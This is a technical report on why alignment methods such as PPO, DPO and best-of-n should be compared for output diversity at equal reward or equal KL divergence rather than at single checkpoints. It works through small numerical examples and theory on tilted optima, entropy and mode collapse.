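# Comparing the output diversity of alignment methods at equal reward or equal KL divergence

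## Why comparing single checkpoints misleads

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It builds a response to a prompt by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further to make its responses more helpful, more accurate or less harmful. This second stage, called alignment training, usually has the side effect of making responses less varied. Ten stories from an aligned model tend to resemble one another more than ten stories from the same model before alignment.

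Researchers often rank alignment methods by how diverse a model's outputs remain after training, and they commonly compare only one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at some point in training) per method. But output diversity depends on both the method and how much training changed the model, and researchers can't separate these two effects with one checkpoint per method.

### The training methods

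Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give those responses a higher probability. A pretrained model may just continue the user's text. SFT teaches it to answer, and most of the other methods start from a model already trained with SFT.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$, the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual assumption behind this step, the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so only the difference in reward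 matters. The language model being trained, called the policy and written $\pi$, then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This algorithm is traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update.

RLHF does not pursue reward alone. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

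averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a fixed copy of the model from which this training started, the KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from it, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, so the policy should stay near that text; and the penalty should stop the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

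Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating responses during training. It starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. Read backwards, the formula assigns a reward to every response under any policy, namely $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the prompt term cancels, and fits the policy to the annotators' choices directly:

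$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to each prompt from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward, without training a policy. It takes n times as much compute to run, so developers seldom deploy it, but researchers use it as a baseline. Its n plays roughly the same role as $\beta$ in the other methods.

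The reward doesn't have to come from people's preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a newer stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the training gains come from domains where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics or code.

### Reward, drift and diversity

Three quantities then describe a finished policy. Its reward is the average score of its responses. Its KL divergence from the reference model is an average log-ratio, computed over responses that the policy itself produces:

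$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the policy and the reference model are identical, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely give. Researchers often describe it as a budget. For example, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, treat the KL divergence that a policy has accumulated as the amount of the budget its training has used.

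Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) define two kinds of diversity in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, using any score $D$ for how varied a set of texts is. For per-input diversity, they draw 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, compute $D$ within each set of 16, and average the results. For across-input diversity, they take one response from each prompt and compute $D$ over the pooled set. A model that opens every reply with the same three sentences scores badly on across-input diversity. A model that has one distinct stock answer for each question can score well on across-input diversity but badly on per-input diversity.

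A "diversity retained" figure is a percentage of the reference model's diversity, so it depends on which model is the reference. This is most often the SFT model, as Lambert notes, though it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. A study that measures diversity loss from the SFT model leaves out whatever SFT removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measure from the base model, before any SFT. The two kinds of percentage have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable.

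### The untrained copy

If a paper ranks methods by how much of the reference model's diversity they retain, an unchanged copy of the reference model would rank first, or tie with any method that lost no diversity. The copy retains 100% of the diversity, both per input and across inputs, but copying gains no reward and is useless as alignment training.

A real training run can end up close to an untrained copy of the reference model if $\beta$ is very large, the learning rate is tiny, or training stops early. Such runs move towards the top of the table because training has barely changed the model. This problem especially affects methods designed to preserve diversity, since many of them add a term to the objective that competes with the reward. Some of the diversity they keep may come from the new method and some from weaker optimization of the reward, and a single checkpoint shows only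 the combined effect.

A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the reference model gives each a probability of one quarter. Per-input diversity here is the probability that two independent samples differ. Method A reaches the exact optimum of the penalised objective for any $\beta$ its user picks. Method B returns the top-scoring response 39% of the time and otherwise samples from the reference model.

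| Policy | Mean reward | KL (nats) | Chance that two samples differ | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Method A, β = 2 | 2.1 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 90% |
| Method A, β = 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 32% |
| Method B | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 85% |

The two rows for method A share an algorithm, a starting point and a reward function, yet one retains 90% of the diversity and the other 32%. If a paper reported only A at β = 0.5 beside B, B would appear to preserve diversity far better (85% against 32%), even though A retains more than B at the reward B reaches.

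In general, write $D(m,s)$ for the diversity of method $m$ at optimisation strength $s$, where strength means how far training has pushed the policy, read from its reward gain or its KL divergence. A table of single checkpoints reports the difference on the left:

$$D(A,s_A)-D(B,s_B)=\underbrace{D(A,s_A)-D(A,s_B)}_{\text{strength}}+\underbrace{D(A,s_B)-D(B,s_B)}_{\text{method}}$$

With reward as the measure of strength, the example's total difference of −53 points is the sum of −58 for strength and +5 for method. The comparison is confounded because it gives only the sum, when the reader wants the method term. Printing the reward in a neighbouring column helps by exposing the mismatch in reward, but does not remove it. If A has more reward and less diversity than B, the table still does not show how much diversity B would have lost in reaching A's reward.

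### Why default settings do not match

Researchers typically run each method at its usual settings. Those settings were developed separately and never calibrated against each other, so a comparison that looks fair can unintentionally use unequal optimization strengths.

The default settings in TRL, a widely used open-source training library from Hugging Face, show how this happens. Its *DPO Trainer* page lists a default $\beta$ of 0.1, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and three passes over the data. Its *PPO Trainer* page lists a KL coefficient of 0.05 and a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. For GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, version 0.22.1 of the *GRPO Trainer* page lists a default $\beta$ of zero and describes omitting the KL term as common practice. Without a KL penalty, the learning rate, the limits on each update and the stopping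 point determine how far the policy moves from its starting point.

Setting the coefficients equal would not fix this, because runs with the same $\beta$ can reach different KL divergences. Doubling every score from a reward model has the same effect on the objective as halving $\beta$, so 0.05 with one reward model can mean much harder optimisation than 0.05 with another. In DPO, $\beta$ is part of a loss over a fixed set of comparisons, and how far the policy moves also depends on those comparisons and the number of passes over them. The exact solution describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but real runs stop earlier. The KL divergence reached therefore has to be measured. The PPO trainer logs it as a separate quantity. The GRPO trainer, in that version, logs it only when $\beta$ is nonzero, so a default run ends with no record of how far the policy moved.

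Choosing a sensible setting for each method separately does not solve the problem either. Kirk and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05 for PPO throughout because it followed earlier work and struck a good balance in their own early trials. They used n = 16 for best-of-n, also to follow precedent and to limit compute. The KL divergence for best-of-n can be calculated from n with the formula $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which gives about 1.8 nats at n = 16. No such formula converts a coefficient of 0.05 into a KL divergence for PPO. The comparison therefore shows how the methods differ as commonly used, but not how the algorithms differ at equal optimization strength.

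Comparisons of released models have the same problem. Karouzos and colleagues report how much of the base model's diversity remains after each training stage of Olmo 3, a model family with published intermediate checkpoints. These figures describe the checkpoints fairly, but they cannot by themselves rank SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as methods, because each stage used its own data, started from the end of an earlier stage, and ran for a length its developers chose.

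### From points to curves

Researchers have known for years that single checkpoints can mislead when comparing reward. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a comparison of algorithms must consider both reward and KL divergence, since a slightly higher reward at a much higher KL is not clearly an improvement. In their controlled experiment, they therefore trained each method at several settings, for 22 runs in all, and evaluated the policies every 100 steps. They did not meaningfully tune DPO's $\beta$ in the same paper's summarisation experiment, which suggests that this practice is hard to keep up. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes curves of reward against KL as the common way to compare methods, with a method preferred if its curve lies above the others. Diversity should also be compared across a range of settings rather than at single checkpoints.

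These curves are based on the idea of a Pareto frontier. A policy is on the frontier of diversity and reward if no achievable policy has more of one without having less of the other. In the four-response example, method B is off the frontier because A at β = 2 has the same reward and more diversity. The untrained copy is on the frontier because no policy can be more diverse than an even spread over all four responses. A policy that always gives the top answer is also on it, so being on the frontier doesn't by itself make a policy good. In practice, researchers see only the best points among their own runs, and the true frontier may lie further out. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the observed and true frontiers for reward and KL in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, and plot one point for each PPO or GRPO checkpoint and one for each value of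 n.

Two plots extend the comparison to diversity. The first has reward on the horizontal axis and diversity on the vertical. The reference model is at the left, with modest reward and its full diversity. Each method's checkpoints, ordered from weak to strong training, usually trace a path to the right and downwards. Comparing the heights of these paths at any one reward shows how diverse the methods' policies are when they earn the same reward. An untrained copy of the reference model no longer has an unfair advantage, because it appears only at the starting reward, where every method begins.

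The other plot replaces reward with the KL divergence from the reference model. If the methods share a reference model, all paths start from the same point, at zero KL and full diversity. Policies on the same vertical line have drifted equally far, so comparing them is a matched-KL comparison. The two plots can lead to different conclusions because much of one method's drift may come from changes that don't increase reward. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across different algorithms. Tang and colleagues, however, use it as a common budget for such comparisons.

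### Who needs the comparison

People choosing a training method have the most direct need for a comparison at equal reward or equal KL divergence. Kirk and colleagues name story generation, scientific research and red teaming (the search for inputs that make a model misbehave) as uses where varied outputs matter. A team building a story-writing tool wants the method that leaves the most variety at the quality the tool must reach, and each method's default checkpoint may be far from that quality. But a customer choosing between two finished models that nobody will retrain can compare them as they stand, because how they were trained makes no difference to the purchase.

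When a paper claims that a new method preserves diversity, readers need a curve of the old method's diversity against reward or KL divergence. Without one, they can't rule out that a weaker run of the old method would have preserved just as much.

Comparing methods at equal reward also matters to people who check the side effects of safety training. Here the reward is a safety score, and they worry that a model trained to avoid harmful answers will also become monotonous on harmless questions or give a single view on contested ones. If one safety recipe leaves more variety than another, they need to know whether it also left more of the harmful answers in place, because a recipe that barely changed the model would look excellent if judged on variety alone.

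## What holding reward or KL equal controls

Two policies with the same reward, or the same KL divergence from the reference model, can still differ in diversity. How much they can differ depends on how close each is to the best policy the training objective allows.

### The most reward for a given KL

Write $J_\beta(\pi)$ for the RLHF objective on a single prompt, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Its exact solution from above, with the constant of proportionality written out, is

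$$\pi^*_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta},\qquad Z_\beta=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z_\beta$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Researchers call this reweighting an exponential tilt of the reference model, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the tilt steeper.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z_\beta$. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

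$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z_\beta-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$$

an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives in a slightly rearranged form. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the tilted policy is the unique best one. Every other policy falls short by $\beta$ times its distance from the tilted policy.

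The tilted policy also has the highest reward for its KL. Since no policy $\pi$ can score higher on the objective than $\pi^*_\beta$ does,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[r]-\beta\left(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)$$

If the KL of $\pi$ is no larger than that of $\pi^*_\beta$, the bracket is zero or positive, and $\pi$ can't have a higher reward than $\pi^*_\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ therefore traces the upper boundary of the plot of reward against KL. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* proves that only one policy reaches the boundary at each KL, as long as allowing a larger KL would still make a higher reward possible.

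If PPO with a KL penalty and DPO both fully optimized their shared objective, with the same reward function and reference model, their policies would lie on this one curve. At equal KL they would be the same policy, with the same diversity on every measure. So if two methods differ in diversity at equal KL (below the point where reward stops rising), at least one of them either optimized a different objective or stopped short of the optimum. The objective could differ because it has an extra term that rewards variety or because it uses a different reward function. DPO may have a different reward function, because it learns its implied reward from a fixed set of comparisons.

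A policy with near-optimal reward can still differ substantially from the optimal policy. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* also bounds this difference. If a policy stays within a KL budget and its reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, its KL divergence from the optimal policy is at most $\epsilon/\beta$. Here $\beta$ is the value that belongs to the optimum at that budget, which may differ from the coefficient used in training. With $\beta=0.1$ and a shortfall of 0.01, the bound is 0.1 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, which converts KL into differences in probability, two distributions 0.1 nats apart can still differ by up to 22 percentage points in the probability they give to some group of responses. Harder training corresponds to a smaller $\beta$, which loosens the bound. With $\beta=0.01$ and the same shortfall, the limit rises to 71 points.

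Actual reinforcement learning runs aren't near the boundary, according to Monteiro Paes and colleagues. They proved that the optimal reward gain equals $\beta$ times the sum of the two KL divergences between the reference model and the optimal policy, one in each direction. They rewrote this in terms of only the reference model and the reward, which let them estimate the whole boundary from the reference model's samples. They did this for summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and for safe answering with a 7-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 responses per prompt. Best-of-n stayed on or near the boundary for every n they tried, up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO fell well below it at every KL, even though the researchers searched widely over training settings and plotted the best run of each, so two such runs at equal KL could still differ a lot.

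Papers usually report KL as a mean over all test prompts, and two methods can reach the same mean by drifting from the reference model on different prompts. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, so it drifts as far on a prompt where the best and worst responses have almost the same reward as on one where their rewards are far apart. The tilted policy barely drifts when the rewards are close and drifts a lot when they are far apart. At the same mean KL, best-of-n therefore reduces diversity a little on every prompt, while a policy trained with a single $\beta$ may leave many prompts almost unchanged and reduce diversity severely on a few.

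### KL and entropy

Entropy is the natural measure of diversity to set beside KL, because both are averages of log-probabilities. The entropy of a policy is $H(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi(y)]$. It is zero when the policy always gives the same response, and $\log N$ when it picks evenly among $N$ responses. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi(y)]}_{-H(\pi)}\;\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]}_{\text{cross-entropy}}$$

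and therefore

$$H(\pi)=\mathrm{CE}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the same identity as a lemma, and some methods for preserving diversity use the identity to penalise its two parts separately. The cross-entropy (CE) is high when the policy gives responses that the reference model would rarely give.

If the reference model is uniform over $N$ responses, the cross-entropy is $\log N$ for every policy. Entropy is $\log N$ minus KL, so two policies with equal KL have equal entropy. The four-response example above had a uniform reference. If method A had method B's KL of 0.19, it would also have B's entropy of 1.19 nats, and its reward would be 2.18 compared with B's 2.09. Equal entropy doesn't make every measure of diversity equal, though. Two samples from A would differ from each other 65% of the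 time, compared with 64% for B.

With any other reference model, the cross-entropy varies from policy to policy, so equal KL no longer fixes entropy. Comparing the policy's entropy with that of the reference model shows what else comes in:

$$H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-H(\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\left(H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{CE}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right)$$

The bracket is positive when training has moved the policy towards responses that were already likely under the reference model. Suppose a reference model has an entropy of 100 nats over long answers to some prompt, and two policies each have a KL divergence of 10 nats from it. The first has moved towards the reference model's most likely answers, with a cross-entropy of 90 nats, so its entropy is 80 nats. The second has moved towards less likely answers, with a cross-entropy of 110 nats, so its entropy is still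 100 nats.

Language models are very far from uniform over possible texts, so this second term is rarely negligible.

### Five answers

A small example shows how much two policies can differ even when their reward and KL are equal. A prompt has five possible answers, A to E. The reference model gives A with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/8. A, B and C are correct and have reward 1, while D and E have reward 0.

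| Policy | Reward | KL (nats) | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.75 | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Always answers A | 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| D and E removed, the rest rescaled | 1 | 0.288 | 1.155 | 0.868 |
| A 0.227, B and C 0.3865 each | 1 | 0.693 | 1.765 | 1.07 |

The policy that always answers A and the policy in the bottom row have the same reward and the same KL, but the first has zero entropy and the second has 1.07 nats, close to the three-answer maximum of $\log 3$, or 1.099. Lower KL does not always mean more diversity either. Removing D and E gives less than half the KL of the bottom row, but also less entropy.

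A perfect score on this prompt requires some drift, because the policy has to stop giving D and E. For any policy that gives only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log\frac{1}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct})}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\text{ restricted to correct answers})$$

The reference model is correct 75% of the time, so the first term is $\log(4/3)=0.288$. For each of the two policies with a KL of 0.693, the other 0.405 nats come from shifting probability among the correct answers, which the two policies do in opposite directions. An even split between A, B and C would have a total KL of 0.519 nats.

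The same calculation applies to any task with a pass-or-fail reward. If the reference model passes 10% of the time, a policy that always passes must have a KL divergence of at least 2.3 nats. If a run reaches a perfect score at 8 nats, the other 5.7 nats come from changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers. The KL figure alone doesn't show whether those changes concentrated probability on fewer correct answers or spread it more evenly among them.

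The tilted policies approach the row with D and E removed as $\beta$ falls to zero. Their KL never exceeds 0.288 nats, because more KL beyond that point doesn't increase reward. The boundary is flat there, and the optimum is no longer unique. On the rising part, two policies that reach the boundary at the same KL must be identical. Different policies can also have the same reward and KL anywhere below the boundary, which is where Monteiro Paes and colleagues found PPO and GRPO.

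### A frontier defined by a reward floor

The tilted family is optimal for mean reward against KL. If researchers measure quality and diversity in another way, a different family can be optimal. Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, prove a theorem of this kind for image generators, as part of the case for a sampling method they call SatisDive. Their family consists of the base model (the reference model, in this report's terms) restricted to outputs above a reward floor $\rho$:

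$$p_\rho(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\mathbf{1}[\,r(y)\ge\rho\,]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one for outputs that reach the floor and zero for the rest, so the surviving outputs keep their relative probabilities. In the five-answer example, a floor of 1 gives the policy with D and E removed. The theorem shows that raising $\rho$ traces the Pareto frontier between satisfaction and diversity.

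In the theorem, a policy's satisfaction is the highest reward threshold that its outputs meet with probability one, so it depends on the worst output and not on mean reward. Diversity can be any measure that depends only on the support, the set of outputs with non-zero probability, and that always falls when the support shrinks. The theorem covers only policies at a finite KL from the base model, which rules out outputs that the base model could never produce.

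Under these assumptions, a policy that guarantees a floor of $\rho$ can use only outputs that reach the floor and that the base model can produce. The restricted distribution $p_\rho$ already includes all of these outputs, so no other policy that guarantees the floor can be more diverse. A policy that guarantees a higher floor than $p_\rho$ does would have to exclude some of these outputs, which would make it less diverse. $p_\rho$ also has the lowest KL of all the policies that meet the floor, by a lemma that follows from the same decomposition as in the five-answer example.

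The exponentially tilted distributions don't trace this frontier. At any finite strength, a tilt leaves some probability on every output the base model can produce, including those below the floor. Every tilted policy therefore has the base model's support, and so the same diversity and guaranteed reward. On these axes, the whole family sits at the same point as the untrained copy.

The result doesn't conflict with the optimality of the tilt for mean reward and KL, but it is hard to apply to language models. At $\beta=0.001$ in the five-answer example, the tilted policy gives D and E a combined probability below $10^{-400}$, yet they still count as fully available under the theorem. The usual measures of diversity also violate the theorem's assumption, which requires both entropy and the chance that two samples differ to fall when A is removed from the reference model. Removing A leaves four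 equally likely answers, so entropy stays at 1.386 and the chance that two samples differ rises from 0.69 to 0.75.

What counts as the frontier depends on the axes:

| Quantities traded off | Policies on the frontier | Best policy at reward 1 in the five-answer example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward and KL | Reference model times $e^{r/\beta}$ | D and E removed |
| Mean reward and entropy | Proportional to $e^{r/\eta}$, with no reference model | A, B and C equally likely |
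| Guaranteed reward and size of support | Reference model above a reward floor | D and E removed (ties with any policy that uses all of A, B and C) |

The entropy row follows from the tilt formula with a uniform reference, where $\eta$ is the weight on entropy. For real text, the row is a poor guide to training because, without the reference model, any string that the reward model overrates would count as a good and diverse response.

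Zhai and colleagues study the case where a user asks for a picture and receives four candidates to choose from. SatisDive changes how an image model draws these candidates, without training it. At several points while the images are forming, it scores each one and compares the score with a cutoff slightly below the best in the group. It steers images below the cutoff toward higher reward and pushes those above it apart. Late in the process, it can also replace a very poor candidate with a copy of a better one, which then develops differently. The main comparison is with Feynman–Kac (FK) steering, which tries to sample from the tilted distribution by repeatedly resampling the candidates in favour of those with high reward.

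The plain image model FLUX.1-dev averaged a reward of 8.60 for its worst candidate, and its four images had a mean pairwise difference of 0.663 on DreamSim, a learned measure of visual difference. FK steering raised the worst reward to 9.54 but reduced the difference to 0.306. SatisDive reached a worst reward of 9.39 with a difference of 0.555. These figures come from a single setting of each method. When the strength of both methods was varied, SatisDive's worst candidate scored up to 0.43 higher than FK steering's at equal DreamSim on FLUX.1-dev, and up to 0.70 higher on another model, SANA-1.6B, with a different reward scale.

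This is a good example of a matched comparison, with diversity held equal instead of reward, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem. The theorem's kind of diversity cannot depend on how likely each image is, and mean pairwise DreamSim does. FK steering also duplicates candidates as it resamples, so its near-identical images are partly due to the sampler, and independent draws from the same tilted distribution could be more varied. The researchers' check suggests that the floor isn't what preserves variety. When they capped the reward at the floor in DAS, another reward-steering method, DreamSim rose only from 0.016 to 0.066, far below the 0.658 that SatisDive reached with its explicit diversity term.

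### Is the target itself collapsed?

If methods that solve the same objective end at the same policy, the diversity of that policy limits what any of them can achieve. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that under common settings this policy has very little diversity. The paper disputes the popular explanation that the direction of the KL divergence is to blame. Minimising reverse KL is reputed to be mode-seeking, meaning that a policy that can't cover every peak of a target distribution will settle on one. The paper argues that this holds when the policy is too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible policy can match the whole target under either direction of KL, so the paper examines the shape of the target.

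Their main tool is the ratio of two responses' probabilities under the tilted optimum. The constant $Z_\beta$ cancels, leaving

$$\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y_1)}{\pi^*_\beta(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

A common setting combines a small $\beta$ with rewards that vary across responses. Suppose the reference model finds two responses equally likely, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At $\beta=0.001$, a value the researchers describe as commonly used, the better response becomes $e^{100}$ (more than $10^{43}$) times as likely as the other. Differences in reward too small for any user to notice can therefore put nearly all the probability on a single response.

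The other setting is a checkable task in which every correct answer has reward 1. The reward term in the formula is then zero for any two correct answers, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever $\beta$ is. If one correct solution is a thousand times as likely as another under the reference model, it is still a thousand times as likely at the optimum, even with a weaker penalty.

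Between these cases, the favored response depends on $\beta$. A rarer response with higher reward becomes more likely than a more common one when $\beta$ drops below the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability under the reference model. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues gave two peaks rewards of 0.75 and 1, with reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicts a switch at about $\beta=0.13$, and the preferred peak did change between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$.

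*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* appears to reach the opposite conclusion, with a proof that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. The proof relies on the tilted optimum giving non-zero probability to every response the reference model can produce. This is true, but the probabilities of two responses can still differ by a factor of $10^{43}$. A response with probability $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice, so the proof does not ensure variety in the model's actual output.

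In the equal-reward case too, whether a policy counts as "collapsed" depends on the standard used. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability. A target that prefers one correct answer to another by a thousand to one fails that standard, even if the reference model had the same preference. Training to the optimum would have removed the wrong answers without narrowing the correct ones any further, so a study that measures how much diversity is retained would report little loss among the correct answers. When rewards vary and $\beta$ is small, the optimum does narrow the good responses, and both standards would count that as a loss.

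Their remedy changes the target by changing the reward. The method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes the good response $z$ that the reference model finds most likely and gives every other good response $y$ the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\left(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right)$$

Responses below a chosen quality threshold keep their original reward. The bonus exactly offsets differences in the probabilities the reference model assigns to the good responses, so they all become equally likely at the optimum. In the five-answer example, a small $\beta$ would produce the even split among A, B and C.

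To test it, they asked a 3-billion-parameter model for a random integer, 1 or 2, and rewarded any valid answer. They repeated the training with several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds. With ordinary training, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Many MARA runs learned to produce both in nearly equal shares. Plots of each checkpoint's reward against its entropy showed that MARA's answers were more varied at the same level of correctness.

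The evidence for MARA as a remedy is much weaker on a harder test than on the toy task. The harder test used open-ended questions, a learned reward model and a 1.7-billion-parameter model. MARA with the usual reverse KL reached a training reward of 15.42, close to the 15.56 of RLOO, the standard algorithm it modifies. It averaged 4.14 meaningfully distinct answers per question against RLOO's 3.88, but that gap is about the size of the standard error on each figure. MARA also scored slightly lower than RLOO on a measure of difference in meaning (0.186 against 0.192).

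In the toy task, most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the untrained model preferred, but some settled on 2. Both numbers have the same reward, so the optimum must keep the original preference for 1 at every $\beta$. A run that produces only 2 hasn't reached the optimum, and something in the training process must have pushed it towards 2. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the conference version of the paper, describes the collapse as built into the objective whatever algorithm is used. That is right about the result of complete optimisation, but it can't explain the runs that settled on 2.

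In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) aim for the base model's distribution with incorrect answers filtered out and the relative probabilities of the correct ones kept. The standard objective approaches this distribution on a checkable task as $\beta$ falls to zero. GX-Chen and colleagues consider it too concentrated, but Kruszewski and colleagues regard it as worth reaching. They attribute lost diversity to the reverse KL that reinforcement learning uses to approach it, which neglects parts of the target. They fit the same target with a family of other divergences, and on a formal theorem-proving benchmark their method covered more problems than any earlier method they compared.

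*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards mode collapse to maximising average reward, and the KL penalty can counteract this pressure but not remove it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that without a KL penalty the policy makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward.

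The disagreement is over whether keeping the reference model's preferences among good answers is enough, and whether trained policies get close enough to the optimum for its shape to matter. The answer to the first question depends on the use. Someone searching for unusual proofs needs the rare ones to appear, while someone who only wants alignment training to do no further damage may be satisfied. The shortfall that Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured for PPO and GRPO suggests that trained policies often don't get close enough to the optimum. Both explanations probably apply in practice, since the optimum can be narrow and a policy can also narrow before reaching it.

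### Choosing what to match

Comparing methods at equal reward shows how much diversity each one loses to reach a given level of quality. This comparison works even when the methods start from different reference models. However, it doesn't limit how far each method drifts from its reference model, so the more diverse method may also have drifted further and changed other behaviour.

Matching KL shows how each method used a given amount of drift from the reference model. The comparison requires a shared reference model and a reliable estimate of KL. Some drift has little to do with reward or diversity. If the reference model opens 1% of its answers with a particular phrase and training makes the policy open all of them that way, that change alone adds 4.6 nats of KL, even if the rest of each answer is unchanged. Such changes are one reason to take the warning from Gao and colleagues seriously.

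The two comparisons can favour different methods. Consider the five-answer example again, with the standard objective and MARA each solved completely. At a reward of 1, MARA is better because it leaves an entropy of 1.099, against 0.868 for the standard objective. However, its KL divergence is 0.519 nats, against 0.288. If both are limited to 0.288 nats, MARA has an entropy of 1.37 but a reward of only 0.91, while the standard objective still has a reward of 1. Neither is then better on both measures, and whether MARA's extra variety is worth the lower reward depends on how serious a wrong answer is.

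Researchers should match both reward and KL where possible. If one method has more diversity at the same reward and the same KL, neither weaker optimisation of the reward nor a smaller overall drift can explain it. Matching both is especially useful when rewards are near their ceiling, because policies with the same perfect score can have very different KL. If each method has only one setting to vary, however, the two match on both quantities only where their curves of reward against KL meet, and one curve may lie entirely above the other. In that case, researchers should report diversity at equal reward and at equal KL separately, and include the unmatched quantity each time.

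## Measuring reward, KL and diversity

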